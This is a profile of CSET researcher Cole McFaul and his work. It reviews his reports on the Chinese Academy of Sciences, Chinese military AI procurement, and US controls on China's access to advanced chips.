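# Cole McFaul on China's AI talent, military procurement and access to American chips

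## Who Cole McFaul is and what he has published

Cole McFaul researches China's science and technology system and what the Chinese military gains from it. He did most of his published work between 2023 and 2026 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. His writing on China covers which institutions produce the country's scientists and research, who supplies artificial intelligence (AI) to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and whether American chips make it stronger. He wrote most of the main reports with colleagues, so the findings belong to all the named authors. The articles he signed in newspapers and magazines and his remarks to journalists are better evidence of his own opinions.

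Michael McFaul, a Stanford political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, is a different author from Cole McFaul but writes on the same rivalry. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026), he called for a middle course between containing China completely and cooperating with it completely.

### Career

McFaul has a bachelor's degree in political science and a master's in East Asian studies, both from Stanford, according to his Atlantic Council profile. Before joining CSET, he researched the political economy of China's international engagement at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center.

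He rose from research analyst to senior research analyst at CSET. In 2025 the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation, named after a long-serving Pentagon strategist, made him and his frequent co-author Sam Bresnick fellows in residence at CSET until 2027. According to the announcement, he was studying the companies and institutes behind China's military AI, the country's basic research, and the stock exchanges Beijing has set up for science and technology firms. He has published reports on the first two, but CSET's list of his work has none on the stock exchanges.

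He was still at CSET on 4 March 2026, when he gave the podcast interview in Security Unwired's *China's Military-Civil Fusion and The Global AI Race* (2026). He had left by August 2026, when CSET was describing his post in the past tense. In May 2026 the Atlantic Council still listed him as a nonresident fellow of its Global China Hub.

### Reports and research articles

The main items, in order of date, are these.

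- August 2023: *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, a short data report that he wrote with colleagues. CSET summarises its findings as strength in chip manufacturing and in AI patents. A Korean translation followed.
- Late 2023: CSET's *The Global Distribution of STEM Graduates*, a blog post that compares countries by their graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), using figures for 2020.
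- 2024: a chapter under his name on cooperation in AI between the United States and South Korea, in a special report from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank.
- October 2024: McFaul, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *Fueling China's Innovation*, described the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), China's large state network of research institutes. Hanna Dohmen, Sam Bresnick and Emily Weinstein were the co-authors.
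- September 2025: McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, identified the organisations that win the PLA's AI contracts.
- February 2026: Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, turned from the sellers to the goods and read thousands of notices in which the PLA described what it wanted to buy. Emelia Probasco is the first author.
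- 20 April 2026: CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), an article that draws on the same body of notices. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI models, whether the user owns the chips or rents time on them.

McFaul may also have written an April 2025 Atlantic Council report on technology competition between the United States and China in the Global South. Happenstance's *Cole McFaul* credits him with it, but that profile is machine-generated and so a weak source, and CSET does not list the report.

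He also worked with three colleagues on a side project comparing how governments approach AI regulation, which they presented at a conference of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in May 2025.

### Opinion articles and press quotations

His first listed article, written with Jaret Riddick for *Issues in Science and Technology* in March 2023, was on lessons from the war in Ukraine. By the spring of 2025 he had written with Bresnick in *Barron's* about the challenge to American AI companies from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An article in *The Hill* from the same period, on China's rise to leadership in key technologies, is the only opinion piece for which CSET names no co-author. His later articles are about the military. He and Bresnick published "Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military" in *Foreign Policy* in October 2025, and then a second piece in *The Hill*, in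 which they warned that looser US controls on advanced AI chips would carry significant risks to national security. Probasco joined them for a *Foreign Affairs* article of 2 March 2026, which CSET lists as *China's AI Arsenal* (2026).

McFaul's opinion pieces make stronger claims than his reports, so quoting one as if it were the other misrepresents the evidence. In *Foreign Policy*, in a passage that CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reprints, McFaul and Bresnick wrote that Beijing had already turned military-civil fusion from an ambition into "a reality", and that their data left little doubt of it. In the report they were drawing on, published a month earlier, McFaul and colleagues found many newer companies among the PLA's suppliers but said it was unclear whether Beijing's fusion policy had brought them in. Both statements can be true, since civilian firms may sell to the army without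 a policy that pushes them to. But readers of the *Foreign Policy* piece may credit the policy, and the data don't show whether it was responsible.

Journalists have asked him about a wider range of subjects than he has published on. The Wire China quoted him in February 2024 on South Korea's semiconductor industry, GZERO Media in March 2025 on the Trump administration's plans for AI policy, and National Public Radio later that year on the decision to revoke visas for certain Chinese students. The BBC asked him about President Trump's decision to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved buyers in China. One of the last items on the list of his press coverage is a *South China Morning Post* article of 24 March 2026, which CSET lists as *US panel credits China’s AI edge to open-source models, manufacturing dominance* (2026). The list also includes newspaper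 stories that cover a CSET report without any sign that he spoke to the reporter, so he has given his view less often than the number of entries suggests.

### From research capacity to the army, and then to chips

McFaul's early work measured a country's resources, such as graduates, laboratories, patents and highly cited papers. Much of it was about South Korea. McFaul turned to China with the CAS report, and then fairly naturally to the Chinese military, because CAS institutes are also among the PLA's leading AI suppliers.

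Military-civil fusion, the subject of the 2025 report, is Beijing's strategy of joining the civilian and defence sectors so that the military can draw on civilian technology. McFaul and his colleagues trace it to an older policy that worked in the opposite direction. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, both to help the economy and to make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. Its planners want technology to pass more easily from civilian firms to the army, and those firms to compete for contracts that state conglomerates have long dominated. Chinese officials now use the phrase less in public. McFaul and his colleagues could not say why, but they judged that the aims had not changed.

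McFaul came to the subject of chips through the PLA's procurement notices. The notices may show what hardware the PLA wants, which bears on a live argument in Washington over export controls, the government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. The goods in this case are advanced chips and the tools to make them. According to CSET's *Reports*, the American rules are meant to keep adversaries from developing advanced AI. One instrument is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It applies only to the organisations named on it, so it matters who the PLA's suppliers are. In the 2025 data, most of the newer companies and research institutions were under no US sanctions.

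McFaul's published work on chips mainly concerns Chinese access to American ones and the US rules that limit it. He has written no separate report on China's own chip industry, including its subsidies, state plans and factories, or how far those factories lag behind Taiwan's. The CAS report comes closest, naming the AI chip developer Cambricon, the processor designer Loongson and the supercomputer company Sugon as firms that the academy helped to found. CSET lists them with the personal computer maker Lenovo as examples of research turned into business. These examples show where some Chinese chip companies came from, but give very little indication of how good their chips are.

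Other people at CSET covered that subject. Dohmen told CNBC in 2025 that China still lagged significantly in chip fabrication because of American and allied controls on manufacturing equipment, and Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Dohmen wrote CSET's September 2026 report on tracking smuggled AI chips. Whether denying American chips to the PLA would hurt it depends partly on what Chinese factories can supply instead, and readers have to look beyond McFaul's work for that.

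### How CSET works

CSET opened in January 2019 as part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. By the end of 2023, according to its *2023 Annual Report*, it had more than 60 full-time employees and had published over 500 translations. It works from open sources, which anyone may lawfully read, such as laws, policy papers, company filings, scientific articles and tenders. Much of the important open material about China is available only in Chinese, so CSET has its own translators. Their manager, Ben Murphy, joined after a 14-year career at the Central Intelligence Agency, according to his CSET profile.

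The other half of the method is data work at a scale that a lone scholar would struggle to match. In ChinaTalk's interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner, the interim executive director, said that one of the hardest jobs is "entity resolution", which means working out that "Google London" and "DeepMind" in a large body of text are both Google. The problem recurs throughout McFaul's reports. A paper from an institute in Shenyang may name the institute but not the academy that owns it, and a contract may go to a subsidiary of a state arms conglomerate. Unless these names are matched to their parent organizations, the largest players look smaller than they are.

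For the procurement research, the team searched published military notices by keyword and used large language models to identify those that concerned AI. More models, run in sequence, then extracted the winner, the bidders and the contract value from each notice. People annotated a subset by hand to check the models' output. The researchers then looked up the organisations that had won at least two contracts, using their websites and business registrations, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent wherever the subsidiary named one.

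For the work on research capacity, McFaul and colleagues compared the academy with foreign institutions using a merged collection of scholarly papers, most of them in English. They then used a Chinese database, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, to see what each institute published at home. That part of the analysis stops at 2021 because the Chinese records were incomplete after that year. They judged quality by counting citations, an imperfect measure, as they acknowledged.

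McFaul and colleagues relied on open sources, which omit the PLA's classified purchases, and they wrote that their data almost certainly understates what the Chinese defence sector buys. They did not claim that the notices were representative. They also relied on each company's own account of whether it was state-owned, and expected many apparently independent firms to have informal or hidden ties.

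CSET is nonpartisan and says in its *Funding Policy* that it does not engage in advocacy, though its publications may assess which actions would promote security. Its largest donor by far is the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $10 million. Technology companies also donate, including some with a commercial stake in chip controls. Microsoft and Google's research arm each gave between $15,000 and $199,999, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Nvidia's gift is too small to explain much, and McFaul argues against the company's commercial interest in his signed articles, where he calls for keeping its best chips out of China.

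## China's graduates and research institutions

China produces more STEM graduates than any other country. As evidence, McFaul cites a 2023 blog post in which CSET compared national education records for 2020, the latest year with figures for every country in the study. More than 40% of China's graduates that year had STEM degrees. Russia, Germany, Iran and India were all above 30%, and the United States, at 20%, was behind France and Mexico. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay puts the annual number of STEM graduates at 3.57 million in China and 2.55 million in India. It gives no clear source, but its figure for the STEM share of China's graduates matches CSET's.

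All of these numbers depend heavily on the definition of a STEM graduate. CSET followed the international standard, which includes construction and manufacturing among the STEM fields and counts every graduate equally, from a two-year associate's degree to a doctorate. An older World Economic Forum count, cited in IndustryWeek's *The Countries With The Most STEM Graduates*, had China at 4.7 million in 2016 and the United States at 568,000. China's annual total is unlikely to have fallen by a million by 2020, so the two counts probably used different rules. The American share depends just as much on the definition. *By the Numbers*, from the engineering society ASME, cites National Science Foundation figures that put science and engineering, including the social and behavioural sciences, at around 40% of first degrees in most major countries, including the United States.

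Few of these graduates will do AI research. Doctorates are a closer measure, and China leads there too. Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues projected in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021) that by 2025 Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 STEM doctorates a year and American ones about 40,000. Quality varies, however. According to Axios' *China's STEM Ph.D. push* (2021), the 42 most elite institutions award about 45% of Chinese doctorates in all subjects, while about 20% come from local or private universities, where standards tend to be lower. The totals also count graduates by where they studied, so a Chinese student who earns a doctorate in California adds to the American total but may later work in either country.

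### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

The Chinese Academy of Sciences supplies a large part of the laboratories and money that researchers in China need. It answers directly to the State Council, the country's cabinet. When McFaul and colleagues described it in 2024, it had 115 research institutes and two universities, and ran a third university jointly with the city of Shanghai. It employed about 71,000 people, nearly 62,000 of them researchers, and had about 79,000 graduate students. In 2023 it spent 62.8 billion yuan ($8.9 billion) on basic research, 28% of the national total.

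The Chinese Academy of Sciences was founded in 1949 and developed under strong Soviet influence. Its scientists worked on China's first nuclear bombs, missiles and satellites. In 1965 the Communist Party told it to build a guidance computer for long-range missiles, and the six institutes involved later formed an electronics institute that still supplies the PLA. The telecommunications company ZTE grew out of that institute. In the 1980s the government cut research funding and pushed the academy's institutes towards commercial work, and basic research suffered. A 12-year reform that began in the late 1990s turned some institutes into companies, reorganised others whose work overlapped, and tightened the evaluation of researchers. It also expanded graduate training and used the Hundred Talents Program to recruit leading scientists from abroad.

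The headquarters of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appoints each institute's leaders, allocates its money and judges its results. Each institute is supposed to have one research direction, make three major breakthroughs within five to ten years, and set five priorities every five years. This probably explains why the academy's AI work is so concentrated. Its institutes published 23,431 AI papers in the Chinese database between 2010 and 2021, more than twice as many as second-placed Wuhan University. Eight of the institutes wrote half of these papers. Students at the academy's university, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, can take courses first and then do their degree research at an institute, where some of their teachers also hold posts.

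The Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes more STEM research than any other institution. Chinese scientists have strong incentives to publish a lot, and some of what they publish is poor, so McFaul and his colleagues also counted only papers in the most-cited tenth of their field. The academy still came first, and in the top 1% it overtook the University of California system in 2018. The number of its scientists on an annual list of the world's most-cited researchers rose from 39 in 2014 to 211 in 2023, when only Harvard had more.

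Much of this lead may be due to the size of the academy, which spent more than $15 billion on research and development in 2022. Harvard had more of the most-cited researchers but spent about $1.3 billion, less than a tenth as much. McFaul and his colleagues reported these figures but did not adjust for spending. They also noted that no academy scientist had won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and warned against concluding that China's way of organising science works better than other countries'.

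The academy also founds companies. It invests through a holding company and a venture capital arm, licenses its research, and encourages its scientists to work part-time in business. In 1984 its Institute of Computing Technology gave 11 researchers the seed money for what became Lenovo. Students at its university in Hefei founded the voice-recognition company iFLYTEK in 1999 with a prototype from a university laboratory. The university's asset company is still the fourth-largest shareholder in iFLYTEK, whose chairman is a professor at the university.

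Its third function is to advise the government. The academy's proposals led to two of the country's main research funding programmes. Its senior members, the academicians, held 20 of the 205 seats on the Party's Central Committee in 2024, up from eight on the 2012–2017 committee. McFaul and his colleagues thought that an organisation that does research, profits from it and advises on who should get funding may put its own interests first, and that commercial work may draw its scientists away from basic research.

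The paper's only recommendation for Washington was to understand the academy better, which is modest given that the academy also sells AI to the military. The appendix shows how little American restrictions affected the academy in October 2024. Five of its institutes were on the Entity List, but they did not include the Institute of Automation, one of the academy's largest producers of AI research.

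### South Korea as a comparison

McFaul has published no profile of China that puts people, papers, money and hardware side by side. He did publish one of South Korea. McFaul, Chahal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, used five measures:

| Measure | South Korea's result |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Samsung had 31% of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2021, and Taiwan's TSMC 67%. Half of world capacity for DRAM, the main type of working memory, was in South Korea. |
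| Patents | 13,720 AI patents granted, 2010–2021, third in the world |
| Investment | About $3 billion in disclosed deals, 2010–2021, or $7 billion with estimates for undisclosed ones |
| Research | 68,404 AI papers, 2010–2021, 11th in the world, but 14th by citations |
| Talent | More engineering degrees per working-age person in 2021 than China or India at every level |

South Korea's rank depends heavily on the measure, and several of its good results are weaker than they appear. One American company's purchase of a Korean video firm accounted for more than half of the disclosed investment. Almost 59% of chip exports went to China in 2022, but many of those chips were only assembled there and then shipped out again. Women earned just 12% of AI-related doctorates in 2021. Of the South Koreans who earned doctorates in the United States between 2012 and 2017, 75% planned to stay there.

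China's lead in the number of engineering graduates comes partly from its large population. South Korea awarded 289.9 bachelor's degrees in engineering per 100,000 people of working age, about twice China's 143.6 and well over twice the American 117.8.

McFaul used these results in a chapter he wrote with Moon (2024) for the National Bureau of Asian Research. He argued that the United States needs allies both to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Beijing's ideas on AI governance from spreading. He considered South Korea one of the most useful because of its chipmakers, patents and engineers. He expected Washington to keep preferring voluntary measures to binding law. The reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied only above a very high threshold of computing power, and he thought they would affect only a few top companies. He and Moon recommended regular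 high-level meetings, joint work on standards, and more academic exchange and joint research. The obstacle he took most seriously was that Washington might turn to the G7, NATO or the Quad (its grouping with Australia, India and Japan), none of which includes South Korea.

### Innovation and DeepSeek

After earlier work measuring China's capacity, McFaul argued against the Trump administration's cuts to federal research in *Washington's science cuts are a gift to Beijing*, published in The Hill on 7 March 2025. He wrote that China had already overtaken the United States in advanced manufacturing, consumer drones and electric vehicles. Over two decades it had raised government research spending tenfold and copied American institutions. The US National Science Foundation inspired China's main science foundation, and China's STAR stock market for technology firms resembles the NASDAQ. The US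 foundation had just dismissed 10% of its staff, and the National Institutes of Health had proposed to cap what it pays towards universities' overheads at 15% of a grant.

He took China's copying of the American system as proof that it remains a core strength. That goes a little far, since Beijing's admiration doesn't prove that the system works. His argument about people is stronger. Federal money helps to pay for 83,000 science and engineering graduate students, including over a quarter of all doctoral students in those fields, and companies are unlikely to replace it because they favour research with a quick commercial use. He still wanted to change the system, with faster transfer of university research to industry and longer budgets for large projects than Congress's annual cycle allows. He also wanted the government to steer investment towards technologies that matter for national security,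 an idea he openly took from China. The spending gap he described has since closed, according to Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership*, which reports that China now spends as much as America on research and development.

His *Barron's* article with Bresnick on DeepSeek had come out a day earlier. CSET's *Chinese AI Is Following a Familiar Playbook. U.S. Firms Should Worry* (2025) summarises their commercial concern that DeepSeek was offering advanced models at a fraction of the price of American ones. Duesterberg was sceptical, asking in *Is Chinese AI All It's Cracked up to Be?* whether the company was a sign of revived Chinese innovation or a "Beijing-coordinated deepfake".

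The warning about price has held up well. By June 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing low-cost, open models, which anyone may download and adapt, as the general strategy of Chinese AI firms, and attributing it to their tighter capital, scarcer computing power and smaller profits at home. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

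Chinese firms may have a second advantage in factories. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), open models spread quickly into manufacturing and robotics, and the specialised data from their use there could improve the next models in ways that American companies can't easily match. McFaul commented on this combination of open models and industrial strength in the *South China Morning Post* in March 2026. The spread of the models is well established, but the commission wrote only that the gains from the data "may compound".

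### Chinese students in the United States

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in critical fields. Nearly 280,000 Chinese students were in the country. CSET had found in 2022 that around 90% of Chinese nationals who came to study STEM between 2000 and 2015 had stayed to work. McFaul called this "a really important force multiplier" in WUTC's *Rubio's move to revoke Chinese students' visas sparks condemnation* (2025), an article from National Public Radio. He considered the openness of American research the country's "No. 1 advantage" over China, which does not attract many foreign students.

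The 90% figure covers only people with doctorates, as OODA Loop explains in a summary of the study, and only those who had finished before July 2015. Rubio's announcement also applied to undergraduates and master's students, who may behave differently. CSET could not update the figure from the 2019 survey because graduates living abroad had answered it less often and the National Science Foundation advised against using it for single countries. The best figure in the debate therefore describes people who graduated at least a decade before the decision, in all the sciences and not just AI.

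The number of Chinese students going to the United States was already falling before Rubio spoke, partly because China's own universities have become competitive in engineering and medicine. The virologist David Ho told Feng (2025), in *American science and technology may suffer if U.S. revokes visas for Chinese*, that applications from Chinese students to his laboratory had dropped steeply since the first Trump administration, and that he is now asked about moving to China himself. One laboratory is thin evidence, but its experience is consistent with the national numbers. If the trend continues, the advantage McFaul described will shrink even under a generous visa policy, and mass revocations would make it shrink faster.

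Trump administration officials argued for restriction on the grounds that students take American know-how back to China, and that some help to steal intellectual property while in the United States. A high stay rate partly answers the first claim, but the few who return may be the ones Beijing most wants. McFaul's descriptions of the Hundred Talents Program and the larger Thousand Talents Plan give some support to that worry. The stay rate does not address the second claim, about theft. The Hoover Institution (2025) raised a further concern, arguing that Beijing welcomes foreign research partners only on its own terms and under its supervision.

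Even so, a connection to the Communist Party is a poor test of risk. Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China until early 2025, said the United States should keep out people with ties to the military or the intelligence services, but he called it shortsighted to exclude everyone with any link to the Party. Since 2020 the United States has screened Chinese graduate students for military ties. On this evidence, that is the better approach, because it targets the students who worry the security agencies without affecting most of those who would stay and work. It is harder to decide how strict the screening should be, because the 90% figure is an average over all Chinese universities, and graduates of the ones closest to the military could stay at a much lower rate.

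## What AI the Chinese military buys, and from whom

China's procurement records are one of the few public sources for screening Chinese researchers and companies for military ties. When the PLA buys openly, it publishes a request for proposal (RFP), which describes what it wants and invites bids, and later an award notice, which gives the winner and often the price. McFaul and colleagues used award notices to find out who sells AI to the PLA, and Probasco and colleagues used RFPs to find out what it wants to buy. CSET had also used PLA purchase records in its 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning*, but McFaul's team believed their own dataset was the largest in any public study.

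### How the team identified AI suppliers

The dataset contains 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. Most announce the winner of a competition, and the rest announce a purchase from a single chosen supplier. The buyer was usually the PLA and sometimes a state arms company.

To decide which notices concerned AI, the team first searched for terms such as "machine learning" and "swarm". They then classified the results by checking project titles against a second, longer word list, and separately had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini classify each notice using a written definition. The team accepted the answer if the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

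Under this rule, nobody checks a notice when both methods make the same mistake, and both use broad criteria. The second list includes words as general as "data", "server" and "analysis". The definition covers anything that "may involve" AI, as well as hardware that could run it and any collection of data, and excludes only medical systems. So some of the 2,857 notices are probably for fairly ordinary drones and databases.

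The researchers then credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, which reduced the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338. Although 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, the researchers sorted only the 338 repeat winners into groups. They classed a company as a state-owned enterprise if it reported being owned or overseen by the state, and as a nontraditional vendor if it reported no state ownership. The research institutions are mostly universities.

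### Private firms win more contracts and less money

| Group | Organisations | Contracts | Recorded value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Subtraction gives the 40 state-owned enterprises, and their average contract value gives the rough count of 410.

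Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts of the three groups but only about 26% of the total value, compared with 63% for state-owned enterprises. Over two years, the average vendor won about three contracts worth some $400,000 in total, while the average state-owned enterprise won about $6 million. Laboratories inside the state-owned enterprises won only 121 contracts, but these were worth $132.9 million, more than the vendors' 764 contracts combined.

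Two gaps in the data could change these shares. About a fifth of the contracts that went to companies, and 36% of those that went to research institutions, have no recorded value. Giving each of these contracts the average value for its group leaves the vendors' share at about 26%. The larger gap is that about $148 million of the $535.5 million in priced notices went to organisations that won only once and that the team did not classify. If all of them were private firms, which is unlikely, the private share would rise to 47%.

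China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts from 155 recorded bids, the most of any state-owned enterprise. Among the research institutions, the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts worth $19.8 million, and 44 of its affiliates appeared as bidders. Its Institute of Automation won five, including one for algorithms that process audio. The Seven Sons of National Defense, seven universities with close, long-standing ties to the arms industry, won another 114. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an led them with 33, including one worth about $167,000 for a system that combines human and machine decisions. Together, the academy and the Seven Sons won nearly half of the research institutions' contracts.

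### Three of the newer suppliers

iFLYTEK Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. They included a speech translation system and software to help commanders make decisions. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFLYTEK, the voice-recognition company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. iFLYTEK then sold its shares, but the new owners turned out to be iFLYTEK executives. The firm counts as nontraditional because it does not report state ownership or a link to a research institution. McFaul and his colleagues disclose all of this in a footnote, and it shows how much the label can hide.

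Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, won six contracts. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. But Tengden's founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, where he helped design the J-10 fighter, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. McFaul and his colleagues present Tengden as a model of what Beijing wants from military-civil fusion, though these state ties make it a much weaker example of a civilian firm entering the arms trade from outside.

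East China Normal University is a better example of an outsider. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that assesses Chinese universities' military and security ties, rated it "low risk", but it won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which the institute did not rate, won a contract for a prototype that helps swarms navigate together.

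### How far military-civil fusion has worked

McFaul and his colleagues concluded that Beijing's efforts to buy AI from beyond its traditional suppliers "may be yielding results", partly because three types of supplier had similar success rates. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61% of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63%. The researchers thought this challenged the idea that state companies face little competition.

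The similar win rates are weak evidence of how hard it is for a new firm to get in, because they appear to cover only the 338 organisations that won at least twice. Any firm that kept bidding and losing is left out. Of the 3,789 organisations that appear as bidders, more than 2,200 never won anything. Each notice names at most three bidders, and the authors acknowledge that their record of losing bids is incomplete. The report concludes that the barriers remain high and that state companies are still shielded, above all in major weapons.

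The evidence of growth is also less certain than it looks. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a 20% increase, although the report puts it at 16%. Their recorded value rose by 12.5%. McFaul and his colleagues warned that missing records from early 2023 ruled out definitive conclusions, but then wrote that the PLA had "significantly expanded" its purchases.

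Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how new technologies spread, has a lower opinion of China's civil-military integration than McFaul and his colleagues do. The number of private suppliers supports McFaul's view, but the spending and the suppliers' locations fit Ding's better. Over a quarter of the repeat contract winners have their headquarters in Beijing, where the largest arms companies are, while only five are in Zhejiang, a fast-growing centre of AI.

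Two years of award notices can't show whether the PLA's suppliers have become more diverse, because there is no earlier period to compare them with. The evidence for diversification is partly the firms' ages. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them from 2015 to 2017, when Beijing was opening the defence market. Those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies, so young suppliers would be common even if the policy had no effect. CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Military* (2025), which announces McFaul and Bresnick's *Foreign Policy* article, describes China as "rapidly integrating" civilian technology into its forces, but the award data do not measure how quickly this is happening.

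The data exclude classified purchases, which could change the findings in either direction. The recorded contracts total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny sum beside a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The secret contracts may favour the state conglomerates, which have worked with the PLA for decades. But a small firm that does well in a public competition can also gain access to invitation-only work with higher margins, and the authors think this is one reason so many firms bid for small sums.

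Beijing has not given up on military-civil fusion. According to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, it stopped using the phrase because the strategy was causing friction with Washington, which would explain the silence that puzzled McFaul and his colleagues. The defence website War on the Rocks reports that plans for the next phase of military reform include deeper fusion and a stricter procurement system, with tighter budgets and more supervision to root out corruption in major projects. If corruption is that persistent, some companies may win contracts more through connections than through the quality of their products.

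### What the PLA asks for

The RFPs describe the goods in more detail than the award notices. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 RFPs from 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese text. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later reports.

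Most of the projects are small and short. Many had to be finished within three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The authors take this as a sign that the PLA is buying experiments and prototypes, paying little for each and expecting some to fail. They also think the PLA publishes such specific requests to reach commercial firms it does not already know. But many of the RFPs require a bidder to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the start-ups the PLA seems to want to attract.

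The Chinese military's most ambitious requests are for decision support systems, software that gathers and analyses information to help commanders decide. Some would follow news, social media and business data to forecast political tension or unrest abroad. Others would help find and track targets, or let one operator coordinate many drones.

At sea, the PLA wants to combine data from many sensors to follow ships and to detect submarines, an area where the United States is ahead. Several requests are for basic data on water temperature, salinity and background noise. Fishing fleets and climate scientists need the same data, but Probasco and her colleagues assumed a military purpose because the buyer was the PLA. In space, the PLA wants to identify satellites and predict their orbits. The researchers acknowledged that the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor detects,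 and that "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbital mechanics, but they included the doubtful cases.

The PLA also wants to make and detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. One request was for a searchable library of material in at least ten languages for replacing people's faces and heads in videos. Another was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. The PLA has also requested surveillance tools, including cameras and face recognition at military bases and software that checks phones, possibly those of its own soldiers, for signs of online gambling.

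Probasco and her colleagues did not count the requests by subject, because many cover several tasks and others are too vague to classify. The "emphasis" they describe on countering American strengths is therefore their judgment as experienced readers. Outsiders can't check it against the documents, because the requests are no longer online and the team withheld references to individual ones because of their sensitivity. They do invite readers with questions to contact them.

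### Ambition and capability

An RFP records what an officer or office wanted at one moment. It adds to China's military power only if a firm offers a product, the product works outside a laboratory, and units learn to use it. Probasco and her colleagues say they don't know whether the projects produced anything usable or how well any of the systems perform. An award notice comes later but shows only that a supplier won the contract.

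The three CSET researchers were less careful a month later in *Foreign Affairs*, where they wrote that their analysis shows "the PLA is delivering". Their main evidence was still procurement documents. They gave the example of drone swarms, but said the PLA was "developing" them, which means it had not yet delivered them.

The same article gives good reasons for doubt. Military AI requires data that is not on the internet, such as classified images of weapons and the electronic signatures of radars, and the PLA lacks much of it because it has fought so little. Ukraine's experience suggests that training drone operators and keeping them from destroying friendly drones matter as much as the drones themselves. Chinese specialists also have doubts. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which PLA officers, defence engineers and academics discussed the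 obstacles to developing and fielding AI.

RAND (2026) analysed more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated journals and found that the PLA regards AI as central to "intelligentization", Xi Jinping's programme for building AI into military operations and strategy. The long-term goal is to match or surpass the American military by the middle of the century. The RFPs are evidence that the PLA is also seeking to spend money on this programme.

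### Decision support and the risk of escalation

Many armies want decision support systems, but the *Foreign Affairs* article argues that China's may be riskier because its leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and see software as a way to make up for inexperienced officers. American policy requires trained people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." Inexperienced officers are probably less able to notice when a system is wrong.

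Their second concern is that a system drawing data from news and social media will take in whatever an opponent puts there, so either side might flood those channels with false signals to confuse the other's software. In a crisis, a commander could then respond to an attack that nobody was preparing. Even without deception, a system might misread a naval exercise or diplomatic statement that Washington intended as a warning. Probasco and her colleagues therefore want the United States to rethink how it sends such signals.

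They also want talks with Beijing on the responsible use of these systems. They do not expect a binding agreement, but hope for shared norms and perhaps minimum technical standards. In *Foreign Affairs* they also proposed unofficial meetings between experts, known as Track II talks. The danger they describe depends on the PLA adopting and relying on the systems, which the RFPs cannot establish. That uncertainty is a weak reason not to talk, because talks take little effort and would be much harder to arrange once both armies depended on the software.

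It is a stronger objection to their call for the Pentagon to experiment faster and use AI more widely, which would add to the speed they worry about. They try to reconcile the two by asking for better operator training and more work on reliability. They also want closer ties with the leading AI companies, and they criticised the US government's decision to declare one of them, Anthropic, a supply chain risk.

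### Targeted screening or blanket restrictions

Few of the newer suppliers are under US sanctions, and some have offices or research partners abroad. McFaul told *The Wall Street Journal*, in remarks that CSET reprints, that the "sheer ambition" of the PLA's projects was surprising, and that their variety showed the limits of America's power to "hammer or constrain" the PLA's modernisation. Bresnick said of the political mood in Washington that "there's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy."

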